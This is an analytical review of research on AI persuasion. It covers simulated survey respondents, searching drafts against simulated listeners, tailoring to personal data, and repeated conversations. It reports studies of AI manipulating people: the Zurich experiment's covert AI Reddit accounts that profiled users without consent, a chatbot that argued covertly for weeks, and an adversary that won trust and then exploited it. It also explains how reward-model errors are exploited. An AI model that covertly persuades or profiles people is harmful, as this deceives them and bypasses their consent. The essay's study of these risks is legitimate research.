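In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments that had measured 476 effects. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 can't just have memorized the results.

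The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This matters little when searching for the best message, since doubling every score doesn't change which message scores highest. He also warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts could still pick out the most effective of those that already exist.

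Models do worse when the choices are very similar. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected pairs of tweets with similar meanings that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other. Most models barely beat chance at picking the tweet with more likes. Likes depend partly on luck, so nobody could get every pair right. But an AI searching through drafts has to compare messages this similar.

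Accuracy also varies by subject. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the results of 78% of 276 real-world experiments. Their predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political persuasion.

### Predicting opinions and predicting changes of opinion

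Other researchers have tried to simulate particular individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. So if someone repeated 80% of their own answers, their simulation would match about 68%.

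Later tests have been less favorable. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) describes a study in which "digital twins" of real people failed to reproduce those people's views.

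Even a simulation that got everyone's opinions right might not predict how a message would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They had three small, cheap models simulate each participant and compared the models' predictions with those of simple regressions fitted to real answers. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, with average errors of about 25 points against 23. But their errors in predicting the effects of messages were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, at about 9 points against 4.

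Li and Ji then chose a prompt the way a campaign might, by keeping the one whose simulated answers best matched the answers of people who had seen no message. This choice made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of 9 cases. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting effects on behaviour rose from 8 points to 44.

The simulated people also acted on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11. In simulations with GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. An AI that practised seeking donations or votes on simulations like these could easily overestimate how often agreement leads to action.

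Larger models and models trained for the task might do better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the real distribution of answers in studies it wasn't trained on. But by Li and Ji's argument, a closer match doesn't guarantee better predictions of a message's effect.

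### Simulated listeners in conversation

Conversations are harder to simulate than single messages, because the listener's views can change after every reply. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, a system to record these changes. They analysed 255 conversations between GPT-5 and Americans about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 usually sent four messages in each conversation, and people rated their agreement with the claim after each message.

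The researchers sorted 84 of these people into two groups by how their ratings changed. In one group of 44, ratings moved only about 4 points on average. In the other group of 40, they moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average across both groups, about 23 points, would be a poor description of almost everyone in them.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the human listeners with language models, as most earlier researchers had done. They tested these simulated listeners with a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. An ordinary simulated listener moved 7.6 points further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the listener's belief from 2.7 to 3.0 out of 100, while repetition moved it from 2.7 to 92.

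With ordinary simulated listeners, a persuader that only repeated itself beat four of the five leading AI models in the test. It beat all five when the listener's instructions also included a map of related beliefs. An AI that practised on these listeners would learn to repeat itself instead of arguing. The researchers didn't test bare repetition on real people, but it is hard to believe it would beat GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7.

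Their alternative uses a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities, so that a change in one changes the others. The belief that short videos reduce attention spans, for instance, supports the claim that social media make people stupid. After each message:

1. A language model splits the message into separate points and judges which beliefs each point affects, and how strongly.
2. The network updates those beliefs by a fixed rule.
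3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

Bare repetition moved this listener 6.9 points less than GPT-5's arguments did, and the useless persuader ranked last. GPT-5.4 rated how human the listener seemed in conversations, giving the network 81 out of 100, real people 80, and both other simulations about 64.

Those scores show that the conversations looked human to another AI, which is different from predicting what would persuade someone. The researchers also compared the simulated people's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions. The average error was 14.3 points for the network and 14.5 for each of the other two, a negligible difference. So the network corrects one obvious mistake but hasn't yet been much better at predicting people's final beliefs.

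### Training a persuader on simulated listeners

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, went beyond testing and trained an AI on simulated listeners. They took the setting from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about how a speaker should choose what to reveal to a rational listener. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters argued for a claim to a larger Llama model, which played the listener. Through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the smaller model learned to write messages that shifted the listener's beliefs further.

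Over three rounds of argument, the model's average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 on a scale from 1 to 7, an increase of about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The trained model also did better with two other listener models, so it hadn't only learned one listener's quirks.

But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the small model gained 0.21 with the Llama listener and 1.34 with the Mistral listener, more than six times as much. At most one of these listeners can be about as stubborn as a real person, and the experiment doesn't show which, if either, because it included no real listeners. The 45 human participants only read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had reacted reasonably.

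Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose messages, then tried those messages on real people. This is the closest researchers have come to testing a simulated audience's choices on real people. The reward model made open models more persuasive but added little to commercial ones.

### How much an imperfect simulation can gain

Suppose that simulated and true effects both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. If a message scores z standard deviations above average in the simulation, its expected effect on real people is r × z standard deviations above average.

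The table applies this to a search through a million messages, where s is again the standard deviation of their true effects. The last column gives the number of messages an AI would need to test to get the same gain if it could measure every true effect perfectly.

| Correlation (r) | True gain from the best of a million simulated messages | Messages needed with perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|
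| 1 | 4.86 s | 1,000,000 |
| 0.85 | 4.13 s | about 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 s | about 80 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 s | 5 or 6 |

At r = 0.5, a million simulated messages gain no more than about 80 perfectly measured ones.

GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 may overstate how well simulation would work on a thousand drafts of the same appeal. The figure comes from experiments on many different subjects, whose effects probably vary much more than the drafts' effects would. If the drafts' effects varied only a third as much and the simulation's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.47. The errors might shrink too, since the simulation could misjudge similar drafts in similar ways. Still, GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second set of 15 "megastudies", which compare many ways of achieving the same goal.

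Even a mediocre simulation is worth a lot of money, though. In the last section's example, where messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, a simulation with r = 0.5 would rank them about as well as testing each on 208 people. Testing a million messages on that many people each, at $2.50 per person, would cost about $520 million.

An AI can also combine simulation with real tests. If it uses the same simulation to cut a million drafts to 1,000, then tests each of those on 500 people, the winner would beat the average draft by about 3.4 points. Simulation alone would gain 2.4 points, and testing alone 2.2. A rough simulation could therefore be very useful to an AI that has some access to real listeners.

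### When more searching makes the message worse

The formula assumes the simulation is no less accurate for messages with extreme scores. In practice, a message can get an extreme score because it is very persuasive or because the simulation badly misjudges it. The harder an AI searches, the more misjudged messages it will find.

Suppose a simulation with r = 0.5 has one flaw. One draft in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 standard deviations to its simulated score but has no effect on real people. A search through 100 drafts will probably include no draft with the phrase, and it gains about 1.25 s. A search through a million drafts finds about 100 with the phrase, and they take all the top places. The winner is the best of those 100, so the true gain is again about 1.25 s. If the phrase instead makes a draft 2 s less persuasive to real people, the winner of the longer search is worse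 than an average draft.

Testing a message on more people averages out chance errors, but running the same simulation more times repeats its mistakes.

AI developers have met this problem when training chatbots with reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured it by using one large reward model in place of people and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers against an imitation, the scores it gave kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, because the answers were benefiting from the imitation's errors. When the imitation was larger or trained on more data, the researchers could optimize further before the large model's scores fell.

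The wordiness of Meta's ad-writing model was a mild version of the same problem. The useless persuader in PersuasionTrace is a more extreme case, since the strategy that scored highest in the simulation contained no argument at all. Moore and colleagues warn that a simulation that differs from real people can systematically favour the wrong strategies. However, a developer who regularly tests the winning messages on real people will notice such failures and can correct the simulation.

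### A simulation that did help steer people

In one set of experiments, a program trained only on a simulation of people learned to steer real ones. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a simple game in which people repeatedly choose one of two squares and sometimes earn a cent. They trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 players until it could predict what someone would choose next.

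They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network toward one particular square. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't reward one more often than the other. The adversary trained for up to 900,000 steps, far more than would have been practical with people.

Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary. They chose the target square 70% of the time, when equal rewards might suggest 50%. The figure in simulation was 76.4%, so about three-quarters of the simulated advantage carried over to real people. The adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice.

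The adversary seems to have learned something specific about people. When the researchers trained another adversary on a standard mathematical formula for learning, it reached only 58% against the network that imitated humans.

Two other games gave similar results. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, but it raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, people repeatedly gave money to a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary designed to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then kept much more. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random.

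These results show that a search on simulated people can find weaknesses that real people share, but not that it can find persuasive words. In the first game, the adversary influenced people through the rewards they received, which is closer to payment than to persuasion as defined here. The trust game looks more like a confidence trick, but the adversary still influenced people through money.

Convictions are also harder to simulate than choices between squares. The players had no reason to prefer either square, whereas someone with a view on abortion may have held it for decades and share it with all their friends. The first game offered two choices and quick feedback after each, so a network with at most ten units was enough to imitate the players. The researchers kept the network small to avoid "extrapolation error", which occurs when the adversary pushes the simulation into situations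 unlike any in its data. A search for messages that nobody has tried would constantly create such situations. Even the Bayesian network that Moore and colleagues built leaves out trust between speaker and listener, and how people react when an argument threatens their identity.

When the simulation turns out to be wrong, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the adversary on people, retraining the simulation on the results, and repeating. They expect this would often work eventually. An AI could improve its simulated listeners the same way, but it would need real listeners in every round.

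## Tailoring messages to a detailed model of one person

An AI that knew one listener very well might not need an accurate model of the public. It could look for the words that would work on her, even if they left everyone else cold. The system that Alexander imagines, with the skills of many great persuaders, also needs this ability, because it has to pick the right style for each listener. The argument for tailoring, also called personalization or microtargeting, runs as follows:

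1. People differ in which messages move them.
2. Almost everyone is open to some persuader, including people whom most persuaders can't move.
3. What people write, buy and search for shows which messages would move them.
4. An AI could read all of it and write those messages.
5. So an AI could become, for each person, the persuader that person is open to.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Most people can remember being persuaded by someone about something important, but that doesn't mean they could be persuaded of anything. A man whose sister talked him into giving up smoking may still reject every argument for changing his religion. The first premise is surely true to some extent, and the gain from tailoring depends on that extent.

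### What tailoring can exploit

Suppose a campaign has two messages in favour of charging drivers to enter a city centre. The table shows how many points each message would move two residents, Asha and Ben.

| | Cleaner air | Faster buses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Each number is the sum of four parts:

effect = overall average + how persuadable the person is + how good the message is + how well the message fits the person

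For Asha and the clean-air message, that is 4.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 8. The campaign can send the better message to everyone without knowing anything about Asha or Ben. Knowing that Asha is easier to persuade helps it decide whom to contact, but not what to say. Tailoring can use only the last term, the fit between person and message. If the campaign sends Asha the clean-air message and Ben the one about buses, the average effect is 6 points. Sending everyone the clean-air message averages 5, so tailoring adds 1 point.

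Suppose the campaign has ten messages that are equally good on average, and that the fit between person and message follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A campaign that always picked the right message for each person would gain about 1.54 points, because the best of ten averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, as with drafts. If its predictions of fit had a correlation of 0.3 with the true fit, it would gain 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.5 points.

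Tailoring adds even less when some messages are better than others for everyone. If the messages' general quality also has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best single message already beats the average by 1.54 points. Perfect tailoring beats the average by 1.54 × √2, or about 2.2 points, so knowing each listener adds only about 0.6 points.

The 1-point spread is an assumption, and it is hard to measure because a person who has heard one message can't then hear another as if they hadn't heard the first. Many of the people Moore and colleagues studied hardly changed their ratings. Because each person had only one conversation, we can't tell whether a different argument would have moved them, as the second premise predicts, or whether nothing would have.

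### Salvi's debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most cited experiment on AI tailoring. In it, 900 Americans took part in 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

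When GPT-4 had personal data about participants, the odds that they would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated humans without that data, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. News reports often say that GPT-4 won 64.4% of the debates in which one side was more persuasive. That figure seems to be calculated from the increase in odds, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, and not from a count of debates won.

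This comparison combines the effects of using GPT-4 and having personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over human debaters, which could be chance. The data therefore improved GPT-4's odds by a factor of 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49. The original paper reported that this improvement was statistically significant, but in *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error. The correct margin of error runs from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase, so the experiment can't establish that tailoring helped.

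An improvement of 49% would be large if real, and 150 debates in each condition were too few to rule it out. Human debaters did slightly worse with the data than without it, though this could also be chance. They had no extra time to work out how to use the data. GPT-4's writing style was about the same with and without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect it used the data to choose which issues to raise.

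### Tailored messages against generic ones

Other experiments have compared tailored and untailored messages directly, and most have found little or no gain from tailoring. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. When it had their age, gender, job, education, country and scores on a short personality test, it moved 34.0% of them towards its side. Without this information, it moved 42.7%. Both figures have margins of error of about 17 points, so the experiment is far too small to show that tailoring makes the model less persuasive. But the transcripts suggest one way it might, which is that the model used much of its tailored replies to empathize and restate the listener's opinion, leaving less room for facts.

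A third version of the AI moved 51% of participants, but it also used invented statistics and had three copies of the model plan each reply together, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from tailoring.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two much larger experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote some participants a generic message and others one based on their religion, income, occupation, party and other characteristics. Both kinds worked about equally well. Across the approaches they tested, GPT-4 typically moved people by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they are evidence against a large benefit from tailoring, but they could have missed the one in the example above.

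Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts and found that GPT-4 worded the tailored messages differently from the generic ones but used largely the same core arguments in both. Information about the reader may not have helped it find different arguments. They then looked separately at people who began on the left, on the right or in the middle, and found no group for whom one approach clearly worked better than the others.

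Researchers already disagreed about microtargeting before these experiments. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a set of political messages and used the results to choose the best one for each type of person, much as in the example with Asha and Ben. Timm and colleagues report that this worked 70% better than sending everyone the single best message. If that message had a 2-point effect, a 70% improvement would add only 1.4 points. The benefit also depended on the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that only microtargeted messages clearly changed attitudes on an immigration policy, but even randomly chosen messages changed attitudes towards a universal basic income.

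The following year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the tailored messages were, on average, no more effective than a well-written generic one. In the much larger 2025 experiments on the levers of AI persuasion, personalization increased persuasion by only 0.4 points.

### The Reddit experiment

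The one experiment outside a survey is also the most controversial. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where a reply that changes a user's mind earns a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract the team wrote while the experiment was still running, describes the procedure for a tailored reply:

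1. One AI read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
2. Other models drafted 16 replies using these guesses.
3. An AI judge compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an AI-run account posted it.

Tailored AI replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic AI replies 17%, and human comments 3%. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 1-point difference between tailored and generic replies is about 8 points either way, so tailoring could have raised the rate by several points or lowered it.

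The generic replies were also not fully generic, because users of the forum explain in their posts what they believe and why, and the AI could answer those reasons directly. The experiment therefore measured how much five guessed characteristics add when the AI already has the person's own account of their views. Experiments with debates and conversations have the same limitation, since any competent AI responds to what the listener has just said. A finding that demographic facts add little in such experiments does not show that knowledge of the listener adds little.

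*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, describes how 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and profiled Reddit users without their informed consent. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the team never published a full paper. The figures in the study's abstract are best treated as provisional, and they cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the AI commented, because the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted.

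### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. Salvi and colleagues' best-known result is a comparison with humans. Other experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one, which can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that messages aimed at the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. If a match adds 1 point to a generic message's effect and a mismatch subtracts 1, the matched message beats the mismatched one by 2 points but the generic one by only 1.

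That study also shows that the effect of tailoring can depend heavily on who does it. Correctly matched appeals raised more than generic ones in its second experiment, where people wrote for their own demographic group, but not in its first, where they had the harder task of writing for several groups.

Studies of personalized messages also measure different outcomes. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reports 33 tests of messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles, and 20 of the tests showed a statistically significant benefit. But many of these tests measured how persuasive people found a message or what they intended to do, and people may like a message that seems written for them without changing their minds.

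Many experiments are also too small to detect the effect they are testing for. Detecting a gain of 0.4 points, as in the levers study, takes about 14 times as many people as detecting a gain of 1.5. With effects this small, a group of modestly sized experiments will produce some positive results, some negative ones and many that show no clear effect.

Finally, researchers may have tailored messages to the wrong facts about people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's argument that demographic tailoring shouldn't help with people who don't think their demographics matter much. A 60-year-old who rarely thinks about her age has no reason to prefer an argument aimed at 60-year-olds. Teeny and Matz expect tailoring to personality and moral values to work better.

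*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, the 2025 experiment with 24 models, offers another possible explanation, which is that tailoring helps more in conversation than in a single message. The levers study makes this less likely, because it tested conversations and still found only a small gain from tailoring.

### What years of private messages could add

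Believers in tailoring can reasonably reply that these experiments mostly gave the AI a few demographic facts, while their argument is about an AI that has read someone's private messages for years. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports Teeny's view that people write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, so their chat histories reveal private thoughts. He gives the example of a science-fiction fan who gets advertisements for fantasy films though she can't stand dragons and elves, a dislike that an AI would find in her messages.

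Given the small gains so far, this could help a little or a lot. Suppose again that the AI chooses among ten messages and that tailoring to demographics gains 0.4 points. Either fit doesn't vary much, or it varies a lot but demographics barely predict it. The table shows what would happen in each case if private messages raised the correlation between predicted and true fit to 0.7.

| Standard deviation of fit | Correlation implied by a gain of 0.4 points | Gain with a correlation of 0.7 |
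|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.52 | 0.5 points |
| 1 point | 0.26 | 1.1 points |
| 5 points | 0.05 | 5.4 points |

In the first case, tailoring to demographics already achieves most of the gain that tailoring can offer. In the last, the experiments have missed almost all of that gain, and a gain of 5.4 points would be about as large as AI's average lead over humans in the 2026 contest. Collecting more data about the listener won't show which case is true unless an experiment uses that data to persuade.

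Two experiments from 2026 used richer profiles, but neither settles the question. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships every day for five days. One group's AI had a profile of each person, based on a survey that typically took 26 minutes and covered their personality, life events and hobbies. Another group's AI had access to their earlier chats, and the control group's AI had no information about them.

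People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the AI or accept more impossible suggestions from it. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take its advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The group with survey profiles might have been put off by an AI that knew too much too soon, but the AI that relied on memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The instruction to personalize may have made the AI's advice worse or more presumptuous. The group with survey profiles later caught up somewhat. The one hint that personalization helped was that people whose AI remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a final task. But the experiment measured how people take advice, and the AI wasn't trying to change their opinions.

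Velez and colleagues did try to change opinions. They asked participants who already used a chatbot to bring that chatbot's written description of their preferences, and gave the description to the new chatbot. Because they did this in every group, their experiment can't show what effect the description had.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried a different kind of tailoring in 2024, with an AI that answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that belief fell by about 21% and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for tailoring to what people think instead of who they are. However, an AI that argues well might have done nearly as well with a standard set of facts, and we can't tell from the 21% figure how much the tailoring added.

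### Whether a hundred profiles are enough

How much an AI could gain by going beyond the hundred or so types that doubters suggest depends on how much of the variation in fit those types capture. With ten messages and a standard deviation of 1 point, as before:

| Share of the variance in fit that 100 profiles capture | Gain from 100 profiles | Further gain from perfect knowledge of each person |
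|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

The number of profiles matters less than what they are based on. Two genders, six age bands, three levels of education and three political affiliations already make 108 profiles, and the experiments with demographic data used at least that much detail but found little gain. So unless people hardly differ at all, these demographic types miss most of how they differ. A hundred types of another kind might capture it, but if they depend on something less visible, such as what a person fears or whom they trust, years of private messages might be the best way to find out someone's type.

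The doubters are probably closer to the truth about public policy. The effects of a higher pension age are largely the same whoever reads about them, so the best arguments for it are likely to work for most readers. That would explain why generic messages full of facts do so well, and why GPT-4 made the same case to everyone.

Personal decisions are different because the relevant facts vary from person to person. A salesman with a hundred customer profiles might know that a homeowner is a retired woman who worries about money. An AI that had read her messages might know that her boiler failed in January, that her brother is moving in with a bad chest, and that she distrusts the firm that insulated her neighbour's loft. No set of a hundred profiles contains those facts, and an honest adviser would want them as much as a fraudster would. If knowing one person well gives an AI a large advantage,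 that advantage is probably in personal decisions, which the political experiments didn't test.

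## Repetition, reach and limited attention

An AI that knows a homeowner's boiler failed in January can bring up insulation today, next week and every week after that until she agrees. It doesn't get bored or discouraged, and it can do the same with millions of other people at once. AI could therefore gain great influence by persistence, even if no single conversation went better than a good human's would. This argument has three premises:

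1. People keep listening.
2. The effects of separate messages add up.
3. Nobody answers back, neither the listener nor a rival persuader.

### What repetition does to belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing.

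Almost all of this research used three repetitions or fewer, so it provides little evidence about a persuader who never stops repeating a claim. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested up to 27 repetitions. People saw obscure facts, such as that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days, for four seconds at a time. A week later, 57 people rated how true those facts and some new ones seemed, from 1 to 6.

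| Times shown a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing raised the rating by 0.62, about as much as the next 26 combined (0.61). Hassan and Barber describe the gains as logarithmic, meaning each repetition adds less than the one before. They found no significant increase beyond nine repetitions.

Nobody had a reason to dispute these facts. Repetition probably does less for claims that people examine. Ye and colleagues report that it doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and they suggest that getting people to judge a claim's truth when they first see it would weaken the effect.

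Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier experiment in which people read an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, which offset some of the gain.

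Advertisers call the point at which an ad stops working "wear-out". In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, people's attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures, and their memory of the ad was still improving steadily at the eighth. WARC, a marketing research service, reports a later study that put the threshold above ten, perhaps because people now see much more media.

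An AI could avoid some wear-out by making its point in a new way each time, which is much more expensive for a human campaign. New wording wouldn't help if the listener is tired of the subject or has noticed that the AI keeps returning to it.

### How far separate conversations can add up

Repetition also has to make up for forgetting. Say each conversation moves a listener by e points, and a fraction k of whatever shift she has built up survives until the next one. Her shift after each conversation is then:

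new shift = k × old shift + e

If each conversation shifts a person's opinion by e, and she keeps a fraction k of her total shift until the next one, the total stops growing when each conversation only replaces what she has lost since the last. At that point e = (1 − k) × total shift, so the total shift is e/(1 − k).

Suppose each conversation adds e = 5 points to the shift in a person's opinion, and a fraction k = 0.5 of the shift remains when the next conversation begins. The shift is then 5 points after the first conversation, 7.5 after the second, 8.75 after the third and 9.4 after the fourth. It approaches but never exceeds 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 points. Once it is near 10, it falls back to about 5 before each new conversation. A persuader who keeps returning therefore gets at most twice the effect of a single conversation, and most of that effect fades within a few intervals after the conversations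 stop.

The value of k depends on how often the persuader returns. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking to 40% of its size each month, k is 0.4 for monthly conversations, 0.81 for weekly ones and 0.97 for daily ones. The middle column of this table applies the formula with e = 5.

| Conversations | Total if every one adds 5 points | Total if the listener can't move more than 20 points |
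|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 8.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Weekly | 26 points | 12.7 points |
| Daily | 166 points | 18.3 points |

A shift of 166 points is impossible on a 100-point scale, so e can't stay at 5 when the conversations are frequent. The last column assumes instead that each conversation closes a quarter of the gap between the listener's current position and a limit of 20 points. Daily conversations then bring her close to the limit but can't take her past it. Going from weekly to daily takes seven times as many conversations and adds less than 6 points to the shift.

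The formula also assumes that forgetting continues at a constant rate, but it may slow over time. If a tenth of every shift were permanent, each 5-point conversation would add a lasting 0.5 points, and twenty would add 10. Forgetting would then set no maximum, and the total could grow until it reached the listener's own limit.

How much of a persuasive effect lasts also varies by subject. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a chatbot argued for more lenient moral judgments. People's judgments became more lenient, and the change was still present at a follow-up two weeks later.

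### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

The best test so far of repeated persuasion by AI is the field experiment that Velez and colleagues published in November 2026. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight:

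- one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion;
- a control group had the ordinary chatbot;
- a third group also had the ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were on a ballot. The covert chatbot shifted this "vote" by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

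Part of this tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, what remained would be about four times the covert effect.

Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect. This is weak evidence that effects don't accumulate, because the chatbot rarely argued its position. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never heard about it. The average user had about three such conversations if the chatbot was arguing for basic income, and about two if it was arguing against. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Because the mentions were so few and short over the eight weeks, the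 accumulation model also predicts very little growth.

The researchers tried to find out whether more persuasive conversations would have had a larger effect. They used people's chats from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded. This is a weak test because the difference was only about one short mention.

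The effect showed some signs of fading. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 when the window was widened to seven days. These people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The argument from persistence describes a long series of full-length persuasive conversations with the same person, and nobody seems to have tested such a series against a control group. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Italians discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same AI once a week for four weeks. The study had no control group, so its data can't show how much the AI changed anyone's mind. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations.

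### Whether people will listen

Participants in AI persuasion experiments have agreed to talk with the AI, usually for money. Outside experiments, most people decline. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used AI chatbots to canvass by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

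Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, gives an even lower figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) willing to talk politics with an AI.

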